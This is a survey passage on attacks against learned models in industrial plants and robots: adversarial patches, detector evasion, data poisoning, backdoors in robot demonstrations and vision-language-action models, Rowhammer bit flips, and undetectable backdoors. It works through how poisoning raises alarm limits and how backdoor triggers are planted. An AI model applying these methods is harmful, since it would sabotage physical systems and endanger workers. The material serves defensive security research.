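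In a plant, the attacker may be able to change sensor readings directly, but the readings have to be consistent with each other. Erba and colleagues studied detectors that learn to reconstruct normal sensor readings. Such a detector compresses the readings into fewer numbers, expands them again, and raises an alarm if the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction is too large. The difference is larger for unfamiliar combinations of readings, which the detector reconstructs badly. Here x is the set of readings during an attack on the physical process, which the detector correctly flags, and the attacker looks for a change d that makes the detector accept x + d as safe.

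The attacker controls only some of the sensors and has milliseconds to compute each change. Replaying old readings, as Stuxnet did, turns out to be a bad idea under these conditions. Unless the attacker controlled at least 95 per cent of the readings, replay caused *more* alarms, because the old values disagreed with the untouched ones. Erba and colleagues did better by choosing values that fitted the relations between sensors. On data from a water distribution system with 82 sensors, changing four of them reduced the detector's recall, the share of attack readings it flagged, from 0.68 to 0.12. (It was already missing about a third of them before anyone tried to evade it.)

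The attacker in Liu, Ning and Reiter's theorem on power grids had to know the matrix that links the meters. This attacker needs no equations, because a model trained on intercepted data can learn the relations well enough. But the attacker must get into the plant's network, which does violate an access right, so ordinary measures such as authenticating sensor signals would help.

### Recent results on robots and simulated cars

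Most recent work concerns vision-language-action models. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) put a printed patch 18 cm square in the workspace of a real robot arm. They assumed an attacker who can use information from inside the model but sees only the beginning of the robot's movement. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a patterned ball 6 cm across in simulation, then printed it for a real two-armed robot. The table gives the share of tasks the robots completed.

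| Experiment | Nothing added | Harmless patch | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, real arm, moving a bottle | 72% | not tested | 12% |
| Wang and colleagues, real arm, moving a toy tiger | 58% | not tested | 8% |
| Yang and colleagues, real robot, RDT model | 43.2% | not tested | 17.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, real robot, Pi0 model | 60.2% | not tested | 28.4% |
| Han and colleagues, simulation, OpenVLA model | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14.0% |

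The drops are large, and Wang and colleagues ran 50 trials for each figure. But in Han and colleagues' simulation, an ordinary, unoptimised picture lowered the robot's success rate by 16 percentage points. On the longest tasks, the success rate was 53.7 per cent with nothing added, 33 per cent with the harmless picture and 20 per cent with the attack, so most of the drop came from having an unfamiliar object in view. The physical tests with the printed patch and the ball had no such control, so some of their effect may have the same cause.

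Han and colleagues also tried their patch on a real arm that was putting bread in a basket. The arm froze when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and froze again when they put it back. This is hard to explain by clutter alone, but it was a single task. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports a lower figure from a real arm, which failed in 42.5 per cent of trials with an adversarial patch (the untargeted attack success rate). Its real-world results were all weaker than those in simulation.

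Wong and colleagues attacked three publicly available driving programs with adversarial patches. Patches meant to stop the car worked against all three, while those meant to steer it changed the path the learned model predicted, but other parts of the software overrode the prediction and the car stayed in its lane.

### A sticker, some mud and a laser

The sticker on the stop sign counts as a "small" change under the definition because it covers little of the sign and every driver can still read the word, even though it may turn red pixels white, which changes those pixels about as much as possible. The definition is harder to apply to a robot's workspace. A ball on the table changes the scene, and a careful robot might be right to move differently around it. Researchers have no correct output to compare with, so they count failed tasks instead.

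Mud can produce exactly the same picture as a sticker and cause the model to make exactly the same error, so the same formula describes both. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, call natural misperception a safety failure and reserve security for deliberate attacks, even where the physical outcome is identical. A deliberate attack is more likely to cause an error because the attacker picks the direction that moves the score by 2, while mud lands without regard to the model's weights, like the coin-tossed noise that moved the score by 0.02. An engineer can estimate how often mud will hide a sign and plan for that rate, but the estimate doesn't apply to an attacker. Still, Han and colleagues' nominally harmless patch, which is in effect a piece of mud, did considerable damage, so a vandal could mislead a model that fragile without any mathematics.

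A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses. If an attacker fires another laser at it, the lidar may report an object that isn't there. Because this sensor attack falsifies the data, it would also trigger a hand-written rule that brakes for any object within ten metres, and the same kind of attack could mislead the tank's one-line rule. It is also an adversarial example if the attacker arranges the false points so that a trained model classifies them as a car, when a person looking at a plot of them would not see one.

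An attack can combine sensor interference with inputs crafted to mislead a learned model. *AD²* (2026) studies simulated driving systems whose visual input is disturbed in ways that sound or radio waves might cause, using patterns chosen by a separately trained attacker. Disturbing only some of the frames made the driving significantly worse. To separate the causes in such a case, one can give the same data to a person or to a reliable hand-written rule. If they are misled too, the sensor is at fault, and if only the model is misled, the weakness comes from learning.

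### Robust training and certified bounds

The most direct defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for a change to the input that fools the current model, then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the right answer on the altered input. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to reduce a digit-reading network's error rate on altered images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. However, the network's average confidence was still 81.4 per cent on the images it got wrong.

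More recent figures come from harder tests. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, against a standard set of strong attacks that could change each colour value by about 3 per cent of its range. A better attack might lower that figure. Morgulis and colleagues recount that a method devised by Carlini and Wagner broke all the defences published before it.

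Lu and colleagues consider adversarial training prohibitive in practice for the large vision-language-action models that control robots, because it needs huge amounts of interactive data and computing and can make the robot worse at its tasks. They give no measurements of these drawbacks. Less demanding defences do little. When Wang and colleagues compressed or blurred the camera images before passing them to the model, their simulated attack still made the robot fail about 80 per cent of its tasks, compared with 81 per cent without the defence.

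A certified bound is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. For the linear model, the score is 1 and the absolute values of the weights add up to 100, so changing each input by less than 1/100 = 0.01 cannot bring the score down to zero.

Large networks need a different certification method, and a common one is randomised smoothing. The program makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer gets a share *p* > 0.5 of the votes, no change to the picture with a Euclidean norm below σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.84, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1, so the certified limit is about 0.5.

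Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) certified 71 per cent accuracy at that limit on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The limit is very small compared with the change a physical object can make to a picture. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colours each, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. A sticker that covers 1 per cent of the picture and changes each number there by 0.5 has a norm of 0.5 × √1,505, or about 19, which is nearly 40 times the certified limit. The vote also requires running the model many times for each picture, and a moving car may not have time for that.

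Other certificates are designed for adversarial patches, such as stickers. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) masks different parts of the image in turn, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, and checks whether the classifier's predictions agree. It certified 62.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet against a single square patch covering 2 per cent of the image. The proof assumes one patch of at most that size, so it does not apply if an attacker uses two patches or a larger one.

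All these guarantees cover single images, but a robot acts on a long series of them. Liu, Guo and colleagues list extending the guarantees to whole trajectories among the field's open problems. If the certificate fails on one image and the arm moves the wrong way, the next image is taken from a different position, perhaps one the robot never encountered in training. The model may then make another mistake without further interference from the attacker.

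## Data poisoning

Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. The false data alters the model's parameters during training, and the damage remains there. Poisoning can therefore affect a robot long after the attacker has left, whereas a patterned ball can mislead the robot only while the ball is in view.

### A limit computed from false readings

Suppose the tank has a second detector that monitors the pressure in the pump's outlet pipe and raises an alarm when the pressure exceeds a limit. The training program sets this limit at the mean of 1,000 old readings plus three standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how far readings typically lie from the mean). The readings have a mean of 100 kilopascals and a standard deviation of 2 kilopascals, so the limit is 100 + 3 × 2 = 106 kilopascals.

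An attacker who later wants to run the pipe at 110 adds false readings of 110 to the archive before training. Ten false readings barely change the mean, but they raise the standard deviation to 2.2 and the limit to about 106.8. A hundred raise the mean to 100.9, the standard deviation to 3.45 and the limit to about 111.3, so the detector accepts 110.

If someone tampers with ordinary data, such as a balance in a bank's database, restoring the right figure makes every later statement correct. At the tank, an engineer can correct the archive by finding and deleting the hundred false readings, but the detector still uses 111.3 until somebody recomputes the limit. A false balance can also survive in an annual report, but an accountant can trace the reported figure back to its entry, whereas each parameter of a large model depends on a great many training examples at once.

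A single limit can be recomputed almost instantly, but retraining a large model is expensive and works only if the owner has found all the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poisoned examples left in the data plant the same behaviour in the new model. They developed a method of machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples without retraining from scratch. Their method needs only some of the poisoned examples, and it reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41 per cent, compared with 5.68 per cent for the method they built on. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning under easier conditions, in which the owner has already identified the poisoned data, and still found that success varied considerably with the type of attack.

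How far false readings can raise the limit also depends on the formula used to set it. If the formula used the median reading and the median distance from it, scaled to give 106 on the genuine data, the same hundred false readings would raise the limit only to about 107, assuming the genuine readings follow a bell curve.

### Choosing data that someone else will train on

Someone designing an adversarial example works against parameters that are already fixed. A poisoner instead chooses data, knowing that the defender will compute the parameters from it. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

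**choose P to minimise L(A, ŵ)**

**where ŵ is the w that minimises ℒ(D ∪ P, w)**

The second line describes the defender's training, which finds the parameters ŵ that fit the honest data D and the poison P together with the smallest error ℒ. The first line describes the attacker's aim. A is the sequence of false readings that the attacker plans to send later, and L(A, ŵ) is the trained detector's error in reconstructing it. The attacker wants this error to be small because a large one would set off the alarm. The formulation also requires that the trained detector not raise an alarm on the poison itself or on normal data.

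The defender sets the pressure limit using only a mean and a standard deviation, so the number of false readings needed to raise it to a given value can be calculated exactly. If readings of 110 make up a share *p* of the final data, the mean is 100 + 10*p* and the standard deviation is √((1 − *p*)(4 + 100*p*)). The limit reaches 110 when *p* = 0.064, which takes 69 false readings.

No such formula exists for a neural network, so Kravchik and colleagues tried two search methods, both of which retrain the detector after each addition of poison. One runs the steps of training backwards to calculate how changing the poison would alter the final parameters. The other, simpler method moves the poison from the normal signal towards the planned attack in the largest steps that don't set off an alarm.

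Many industrial detectors retrain regularly on new data because a plant's normal behaviour changes over time, which engineers call concept drift. A detector that never retrained would eventually raise alarms about ordinary operation. A sensible program retrains only on readings that caused no alarm, so an attacker has to work in small steps. At the tank, this rule keeps out a sudden reading of 110. But the attacker can start with a hundred readings of 106, which are just within the limit and raise it to 108.3. A hundred readings of 108 then raise it to 110.8, so a reading of 110 no longer causes an alarm.

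An attacker can poison a plant's training data without access to the archive where it is stored. The plant records whatever its pressure sensor reports, so anyone who can falsify the sensor's readings can also falsify the training data. Online services that learn from their users have a similar problem, but an attacker has to send them something over the network, while a radio transmitter in the next room can falsify a plant's sensor readings.

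### Degrading a model and planting a backdoor

Poisoning can make a model worse in general or only in circumstances that the attacker chooses. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) distinguishes attacks on a detector's availability, which cause many false alarms on valid data, from attacks on its integrity, which make it miss an attack. Raising the pressure limit is an integrity attack, but it also affects cases the attacker did not choose, since the detector will now miss a pressure of 110 caused by a blocked pipe.

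A backdoor is more selective. It is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The tank's learned controller shows how this can happen. It runs the pump when 16 − 10 × (level) is above zero. Suppose it has one more input, a maintenance switch, which is 0 in every honest record:

**score = 16 − 10 × (level) + *c* × (switch)**

The attacker adds some records in which the switch is 1, the tank is nearly full and the operator is running the pump. To fit these records, the training program raises *c*, say to 5. The controller behaves exactly as before when the switch is 0, but when the switch is 1, the score at the rim is 16 − 20 + 5 = 1, so the pump keeps running and the tank overflows.

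Testing this controller on honest records can't reveal the backdoor, because *c* is multiplied by zero in all of them. Further training on honest records won't remove it either, because changing *c* doesn't change the controller's errors on them. In a real network, however, the same parameters handle both ordinary and triggered inputs, so retraining on honest records usually weakens a backdoor somewhat.

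The nearest counterpart to data poisoning in conventional software is a logic bomb, code that a dishonest programmer adds to do damage on a certain date or when a certain name disappears from the payroll. It also passes ordinary tests, but a reviewer who reads the program can find the line that checks the date and delete the bomb.

### Poisoned detectors at a water plant

Much of the evidence on industrial detectors comes from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a scaled-down plant in Singapore. Its dataset records 51 sensor and actuator values every second over seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers carried out 36 attacks.

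The early studies examined detectors that keep learning and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Kravchik and Shabtai tried to poison a small network so that it would accept ten of the SWaT attacks, and failed with all ten at full strength. When they weakened the attacks, four got through, one of them without any poisoned data. Modelling more sensors or lowering the alarm threshold stopped all four. They concluded that such detectors are hard to poison, possibly because physical laws tie the readings together and a small network has few parameters with which to learn an exception.

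In the later study with Biggio, the simpler search method succeeded for all seven attacks tested when the detector examined two time steps at once, often with only one or two poisoned sequences. With 10, 20 or 30 time steps, it succeeded for six of the seven. The attacker falsified a single sensor but knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain. The choice of attacks probably explains part of the reversal. The later study simulated changes no larger than the width of the sensor's normal range, while one attack in the earlier study pushed a water level to 1.8 on a scale where the highest value in training was 1.0.

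Kravchik and colleagues also tested a defence that uses two detectors, one for short sequences and one for long ones, either of which can raise the alarm. On artificial signals, one attack needed 8 poisoned sequences against the first detector alone and 5 against the second alone, but 62 against both together.

Many plants train a detector once on archived data and then install it. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, published a test of 11 such detectors on SWaT in August. All of them learn only from data that is supposed to be normal, and the experimenters contaminated this data in three ways:

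- Random injection added randomly chosen readings from real attacks, as if they were normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection added the attack readings closest to the average normal state.
- Feature noise slightly disturbed some of the normal readings.

Contamination was 1, 3, 5 or 10 per cent of the clean training data. The table gives each detector's F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that were justified) and is 1 for a perfect detector. The last column gives the largest drop in F1 across the twelve combinations of method and amount.

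| Detector | How it judges a new reading | F1 with clean training | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABOD | Angles to nearby training readings | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| LOF | How densely training readings surround it | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| LSTM-AE | Neural reconstruction of 30 readings in a row | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| AE | Neural reconstruction of one reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
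| CBLOF | Distance to clusters of training readings | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| MCD | Distance from a centre computed without outliers | 0.726 | 0.126 |
| SVM | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Linear reconstruction | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| HBOS | How common each value is by itself | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| IForest | How quickly random splits isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Two of the three detectors whose scores fell most were among the four best on clean data. With 1 per cent random injection, ABOD's score fell from 0.874 to about 0.305 and LSTM-AE's from 0.881 to about 0.440. Feature noise made little difference to any detector, but Ozbek and colleagues tested only one small noise level.

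A few poisoned readings can be enough to make KNN miss an attack, because it raises an alarm only when the fifth-nearest training reading is far away. If the training data contains five readings from an attack, a similar reading later has five close neighbours and looks normal, however many normal readings there are elsewhere. The pressure limit depends on all the readings, so 1 per cent poisoned data moved it by less than 1 kilopascal.

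The experimenters made the contamination more effective by dividing the readings at random between training and test data for every detector except LSTM-AE. Two readings taken a second apart in the same attack could therefore end up in different sets, so the poisoned training readings were often almost identical to those the detector later had to find. An attacker who has planned a particular attack might be able to insert such similar readings, but contamination from an archiving mistake would be less likely to match the next attack so closely.

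The test used poison that was not optimised against any detector, so PCA's good result is weak evidence that it would withstand a skilled attacker. Ozbek and colleagues cite work from 2009 in which Rubinstein and others distorted PCA detectors with poison designed for that purpose. Stability under poisoning also isn't much use by itself. Poisoning did not worsen IForest's performance, but IForest missed 42 per cent of the attack readings even after clean training.

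### Poisoned robot demonstrations

An attacker can poison a robot that learns from demonstrations by tampering with the recordings used to train it. To make these recordings, a person steers a robot arm through a task while a computer records the camera images and movements, which a model then learns to imitate. Collecting demonstrations is slow, so developers often use other people's. The recordings don't include a description of what each movement is meant to do, so one in which the arm drops a screw still passes as valid data.

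*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes only the training demonstrations. After training with five altered recordings, 10 per cent of the total, two commercial arms dropped an object when a certain ordinary item was in view. This happened in 8 to 10 out of 10 runs, depending on the arm and the task. Without the trigger, the arms completed the task in 8 to 10 out of 10 runs. Their movements stayed within their speed and force limits, so a safety system that checks only those limits would not have intervened.

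The trigger doesn't have to be visible. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, used the arm's starting pose. The attack again poisoned 10 per cent of the data and required no access to the victim's model or training program. Across five models and five tasks on a small 3D-printable arm, the robot failed its task in 89.5 to 98.3 per cent of triggered trials, although one model, ACT, also failed in about a fifth of trials without the trigger. The attacker needs somebody to set the pose, and Guo and colleagues suggest a maintenance technician. The technician could also sabotage the arm by loosening a bolt, but an inspector could find that.

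Guo and colleagues also propose a benign use for such a backdoor, as a watermark that lets a dataset's owner test whether a competitor's robot has learned from the data without permission. The watermark is still a backdoor by the usual definition, and the competitor's customers would have a robot that fails if it happens to start in the wrong pose.

Making a robot fail is much easier than making it do something specific. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack with the harder aim of making a robot ignore its instructions when a certain object is on the table, and instead pick up that object and place it on a plate. Only 1 per cent of the demonstrations were poisoned examples of this behaviour.

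In simulation, the vision-language-action model OpenVLA-OFT completed the attacker's task in 86.4 per cent of triggered trials. Without the trigger, it completed its proper task in 95.2 per cent of trials, compared with a published 97.6 per cent for the unpoisoned model. An earlier attack, GoBA, completed the attacker's task in only 7.6 per cent of trials with the same amount of poison. But it made the robot fail its proper task in 93.6 per cent of trials, so it would also have looked like a strong attack if judged by that failure rate.

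Huang and colleagues trained a real robot arm on 200 clean and 2 poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. With the trigger present, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials (57.5 per cent) and failed its proper task in 72. Without the trigger, it succeeded at its proper task 60 per cent of the time, against 62.5 per cent for a robot trained without poisoned demonstrations, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Clutter is a less plausible explanation here than in the experiments with patches and balls, because an unfamiliar object might make a robot fumble but is unlikely to make it place that object on a plate.

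Huang and colleagues used the model's parameters to design the trigger object and ran the training themselves. They trained one set of parameter changes on the clean demonstrations and another on the poisoned ones, then merged the two into a single model. An attacker who only contributed recordings to a shared dataset could not do this. The study therefore combines data poisoning with model tampering, and its attacker is closer to a malicious model supplier than to a malicious demonstrator.

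In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the design of the trigger contributed more to the attack's success than control of the training. When they kept the designed trigger but trained on clean and poisoned demonstrations together, with a single set of changes to the model, the robot still completed the attacker's task in 68.8 per cent of trials. When they kept the special training but used an ordinary object as the trigger, the rate was 20.4 per cent. Designing the trigger also requires the model's parameters, but anyone can download those of a public model.

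Percentages can make these attacks seem harder or easier than they are. The 10 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' attack was five recordings, and the 1 per cent in Huang and colleagues' attack was two recordings per task. A single dishonest contributor could produce that many in an afternoon.

### Data provenance

Data provenance is the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance on the subject from American and foreign agencies for critical infrastructure operators and others. A summary of the guidance, Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*, lists a signed database of sources, cryptographic hashes for stored and transmitted data, and digital signatures on revisions. For external datasets, the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) describes a policy of authenticating every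 source, screening for malicious or inaccurate material, and requiring vendors to verify the data they provide.

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file that changes if even one reading in the file changes. If the tank's archive stored a signed hash of each day's readings, a hundred values of 110 that an attacker inserted later would be easy to detect. Signed hashes would also reveal changes made to robot demonstrations after the contributor had signed them.

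Signing the data would not stop the gradual attack through the pressure sensor, because the false readings arrive by the proper route and the archive signs them along with the rest. A dishonest demonstrator can likewise put a valid signature on a poisoned recording. Provenance therefore does not establish veracity in Gollmann's sense.

Provenance is more useful once some of the poisoned data has been found. Without it, an owner who finds three bad recordings among thousands doesn't know how many remain, and Schoepf and Foster warn that retraining fails in this situation. Provenance lets the owner remove everything from the same contributor or sensor and retrain on the rest. This discards some clean data and misses anything an accomplice submitted under another name, but the owner doesn't have to recognise each poisoned example.

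### Detecting a backdoor while the robot runs

An owner who receives a finished model may never see its training data, and can then only monitor the model in operation or modify it to remove the effects of poisoning.

Retraining a poisoned model on clean demonstrations helps only a little. After 5,000 further steps of clean training, Huang and colleagues' simulated robot still completed the attacker's task in 73.4 per cent of triggered trials, down from 86.4 per cent. Its success rate at its proper task also fell, from 95.2 to 90.2 per cent, so some of the apparent improvement may only reflect a general decline in the robot's performance.

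Zhang and colleagues had more success cleaning the camera image before it reaches the model. Their program searches for suspicious regions outside the robot's work area and removes them. With the trigger present, the arm completed its sorting task in all five runs, whereas after clean retraining it completed none. The defence slowed the arm only slightly, from 32 work cycles in ten minutes to 29 on a small onboard computer. But it relies on the trigger being visible and away from the task, so it wouldn't detect a starting pose used as a trigger. Guo and colleagues tested image compression against their pose trigger, which still caused failure in 86 per cent of trials when the images were reduced to half quality.

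*TMT* (2026) describes a detector that monitors a neural network's internal values. The network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into the next. The detector learns from trusted runs what the first list normally looks like and how the lists normally change between layers. It raises an alarm when either departs too far from the pattern. It needs no examples of the trigger, but it must have access to the internal values.

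Detection is difficult because an unfamiliar task also looks abnormal. The experimenters therefore trained the detector on three simulated tasks and tested it on other tasks against three kinds of backdoor.

| Effect of the backdoor | Triggered runs detected | Ordinary runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The robot fails its task | 100% | 0.57% |
| The robot pursues the attacker's goal | 83.43% | 8.57% |
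| The robot opens its gripper | 73.6% | 0% |

A backdoor that steers the robot towards the attacker's goal is harder to recognise because each movement, such as reaching for a cup, also occurs in normal work. Deep SVDD, an older anomaly detector, flagged 42.86 per cent of the triggered runs and the same percentage of ordinary ones, so its alarms did not help to identify triggered runs. *TMT*'s detector did far better, but its false alarm rate of 8.57 per cent would still be a problem in a factory. If the trigger appeared in one run out of 1,000, operators would get about 86 false alarms for every real trigger and might soon stop paying attention.

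Detection can also come too late. For the gripper backdoor, the alarm came on average 5.68 decisions after the trigger appeared, and each decision covers several movements, so the robot may already have dropped what it was holding by then.

On a real robot arm, the detector caught every triggered run of the attacker's-goal backdoor and raised no false alarms. But RND, a general anomaly detector that had caught only 0.57 per cent of such runs in the simulation, did the same. The real-world test was probably so easy that even a poor detector could pass it.

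*TMT* also tries to remove the backdoor by training a copy of the model to respond to images with the trigger as the original responds to the same images without it. In simulation, this raised the model's success rate when the trigger was present from almost zero to between 92.2 and 95.5 per cent. Training requires pairs of matching images with and without the trigger, so the defender must already know what the trigger is.

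## Model tampering and the model supply chain

Model tampering means changing a model's parameters or file after or outside its legitimate training. For example, the tank's learned controller runs the pump when 16 − 10 × (level) is above zero. An attacker who can edit the file that stores these numbers can make the tank overflow without poisoning any training records. Changing the 16 to 21 moves the switching point from 1.6 m to 2.1 m, which is above the rim.

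Changing a model's parameters differs from installing malware, which a virus scanner can detect by looking for harmful instructions or programs that behave suspiciously. The number 21 contains no instructions, and the program that does the arithmetic is legitimate. The change is more like altering a setting, such as setting the target level in the one-line rule to 2.1 m. But an engineer who sees that setting knows it is wrong, whereas nobody knows what the forty-millionth parameter of a vision model should be. The only way to check that parameter is to compare it with a trusted copy.

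### Routes to the parameters

An attacker with access to the controller, or to the server that stores its model, can replace the model file or hide ordinary malware in it. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can hold instructions that run when a program loads the model. A scanner can look for these instructions, and formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, cannot hold them. Neither measure protects against altered parameters.

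A compromised update reaches many machines at once. In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into updates for Orion, SolarWinds's network-monitoring program, and the company signed and distributed them. An attacker could add an altered model to a robot maker's update in the same way.

The supplier of a model may also be the attacker. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, a large public repository. Those who download it usually can't see how it was trained. Liu, Guo and colleagues classify attacks by the first trust boundary the attacker crosses. By that rule, a backdoor built into a model before delivery is a supply-chain attack, even if its trigger is an object that somebody puts in front of the camera a year later.

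CISA warns in its guidance that manipulated models or deployment software could produce wrong outputs and also bypass a plant's safety measures. Attackers can also tamper with a model without changing its file, by causing faults in the memory that holds its parameters.

### What one bit can do

Computers often store a parameter as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent E and 23 for a fraction. Leaving aside the sign and some special cases, the value is

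**(1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 127)**

For 0.5, the fraction is 0 and the exponent field E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit of E gives 11111110, or 254, which changes the value to 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes 0.5 to about 0.50000006.

The tank's parameter *b* = 10 has a stored exponent of 130, or 10000010 in binary. The top bit is already 1, so flipping that bit makes *b* almost zero. The score is then about 16 at every level, and the pump never stops.

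Memory chips store bits as small electric charges. If a program reads one row of memory cells many thousands of times in quick succession, charge can leak in a nearby row and flip a bit there. This is called Rowhammer. The program never writes to the nearby row, so ordinary access controls don't prevent it.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first such flips on a separate graphics card, or GPU, the type of processor that runs most large models. Their attacker runs an ordinary program on a card that several customers use in turn. They found eight bits they could flip in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, then placed an image classifier's parameters over one of them. They tried 50 positions for each bit and reported the largest drop in accuracy. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit parameter reduced one classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.26 to 0.02 per cent,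 no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. Flipping a bit in the fraction reduced it only to 80.24 per cent.

Models on robots often use 8-bit integers to save memory. Flipping one bit can then change a parameter by no more than about the size of the largest parameter in its group, which rules out values like 10^38. Gao, Chen and colleagues found in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) that a few flips can still disable a robot if the attacker calculates which parameters most affect its movements. The table gives classification accuracy for ResNet50 and AlexNet and the share of completed tasks for the robots.

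| Model | Bits flipped | How | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, image classifier | 1 | Real memory fault, A6000 | 80.26% | 0.02% |
| AlexNet, image classifier | 1 | Real memory fault, A6000 | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| OpenVLA, simulated robot | 3 chosen | Changed in software | 88% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, simulated robot | 300 random | Changed in software | 88% | 80% |
| π0, simulated robot | about 100 chosen | Changed in software | 70% | 0% |
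| π0.5, real robot arm | 100 chosen | Changed in software | 70% | 0% |
| π0.5, real robot arm | 100 random | Changed in software | 70% | 80% |

The real arm attempted one task 20 times in each condition, so the apparent improvement with random flips is probably chance. Cosmic rays and ageing chips also flip bits, and an engineer who tested the 8-bit OpenVLA with 300 random faults would rightly conclude that it tolerates such accidents well. But that result would be badly misleading about an attacker who chooses which bits to flip.

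None of these experiments disabled a robot through a real memory fault. Gao and colleagues note that attacks on real hardware have achieved numbers of bit flips comparable to the one to five needed to disable the more fragile robot models, but those flips must also hit the right parameters. They don't claim that an attacker could produce the 100 or more flips needed for π0 and π0.5. Lin and colleagues saw no flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

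The attacker must also run a program on the same hardware as the model. That is plausible for a robot whose model runs in a shared data centre. An attacker who can already run programs on a robot's own computer may have easier ways to cause harm.

### A backdoor made of 68 flipped bits

A disabled robot is easy to notice. Gao and colleagues also tried to make one fail only when it saw a chequered pattern, but their bit flips ruined its normal performance too. In November, *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) succeeded with 68 bit flips and no retraining.

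Zhao and colleagues' method has the same structure as the tank's backdoor, in which a term *c* × (switch) was zero until somebody turned the switch. A vision-language-action model computes thousands of intermediate numbers for each patch of an image. They flip 60 bits so that one of these numbers is positive where the trigger object appears and negative elsewhere. The network's next step reduces negative values almost to zero, so this number has little effect in ordinary scenes. Another eight flips, all in one later parameter, magnify the number enough to disrupt the robot's movements when the object is in view.

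In simulation, the attack's success rate in making the robot fail its task was between 90.22 and 100 per cent across two models and four sets of tasks. Without the trigger, the robots' task success rate fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The trigger was fairly specific. When it was a red mug, one robot still completed at least 94 per cent of its tasks beside a blue mug, but only 65 to 83 per cent beside an orange one.

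The small number of bit flips matters only if the attacker has to use memory faults, because someone who can edit the model file can change as many parameters as they like.

### Protecting the memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it repair a single flipped bit. It stopped Lin and colleagues' attack, but it makes machine-learning programs 3 to 10 per cent slower and is usually off by default on cards like the A6000. It can also miscorrect data when several bits flip close together, and *GPUThor* (2026) presents a Rowhammer attack on GPUs that have this protection. Attackers can also target data other than the model's parameters. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes flipping bits in the tables that control which parts of GPU memory a program may use, which can give the attacker access to all of that memory.

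Gao and colleagues estimate that checking every parameter of a seven-billion-parameter model would take about 0.9 GB of extra memory. They tried protecting only the most influential 3.1 per cent of parameters and let the attacker choose new targets among the rest. After 100 bit flips, OpenVLA still completed 60 per cent of its tasks. The same approach failed on π0, even when they protected 14 per cent of the part that generates its movements.

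### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A dishonest supplier controls the whole model and can take time to hide a backdoor well. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no practical test can reveal such a backdoor.

In their definition, honest training produces a classifier h, while dishonest training produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. The key lets the supplier reverse h̃'s answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

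A supplier can backdoor any model with almost no risk of detection if the customer can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The supplier adds a component that treats some digits of the input as a message and others as a digital signature on it, and changes the output when the signature is valid. Only the holder of the secret key can produce valid signatures, so a customer without it will practically never find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. If a random input had one chance in 2^128 of carrying a valid signature, a customer trying a billion inputs a second would need about 10^22 years to find one.

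This proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This assumption is unproven, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. The construction is not designed to hide the signature checker from a customer who examines the parameters.

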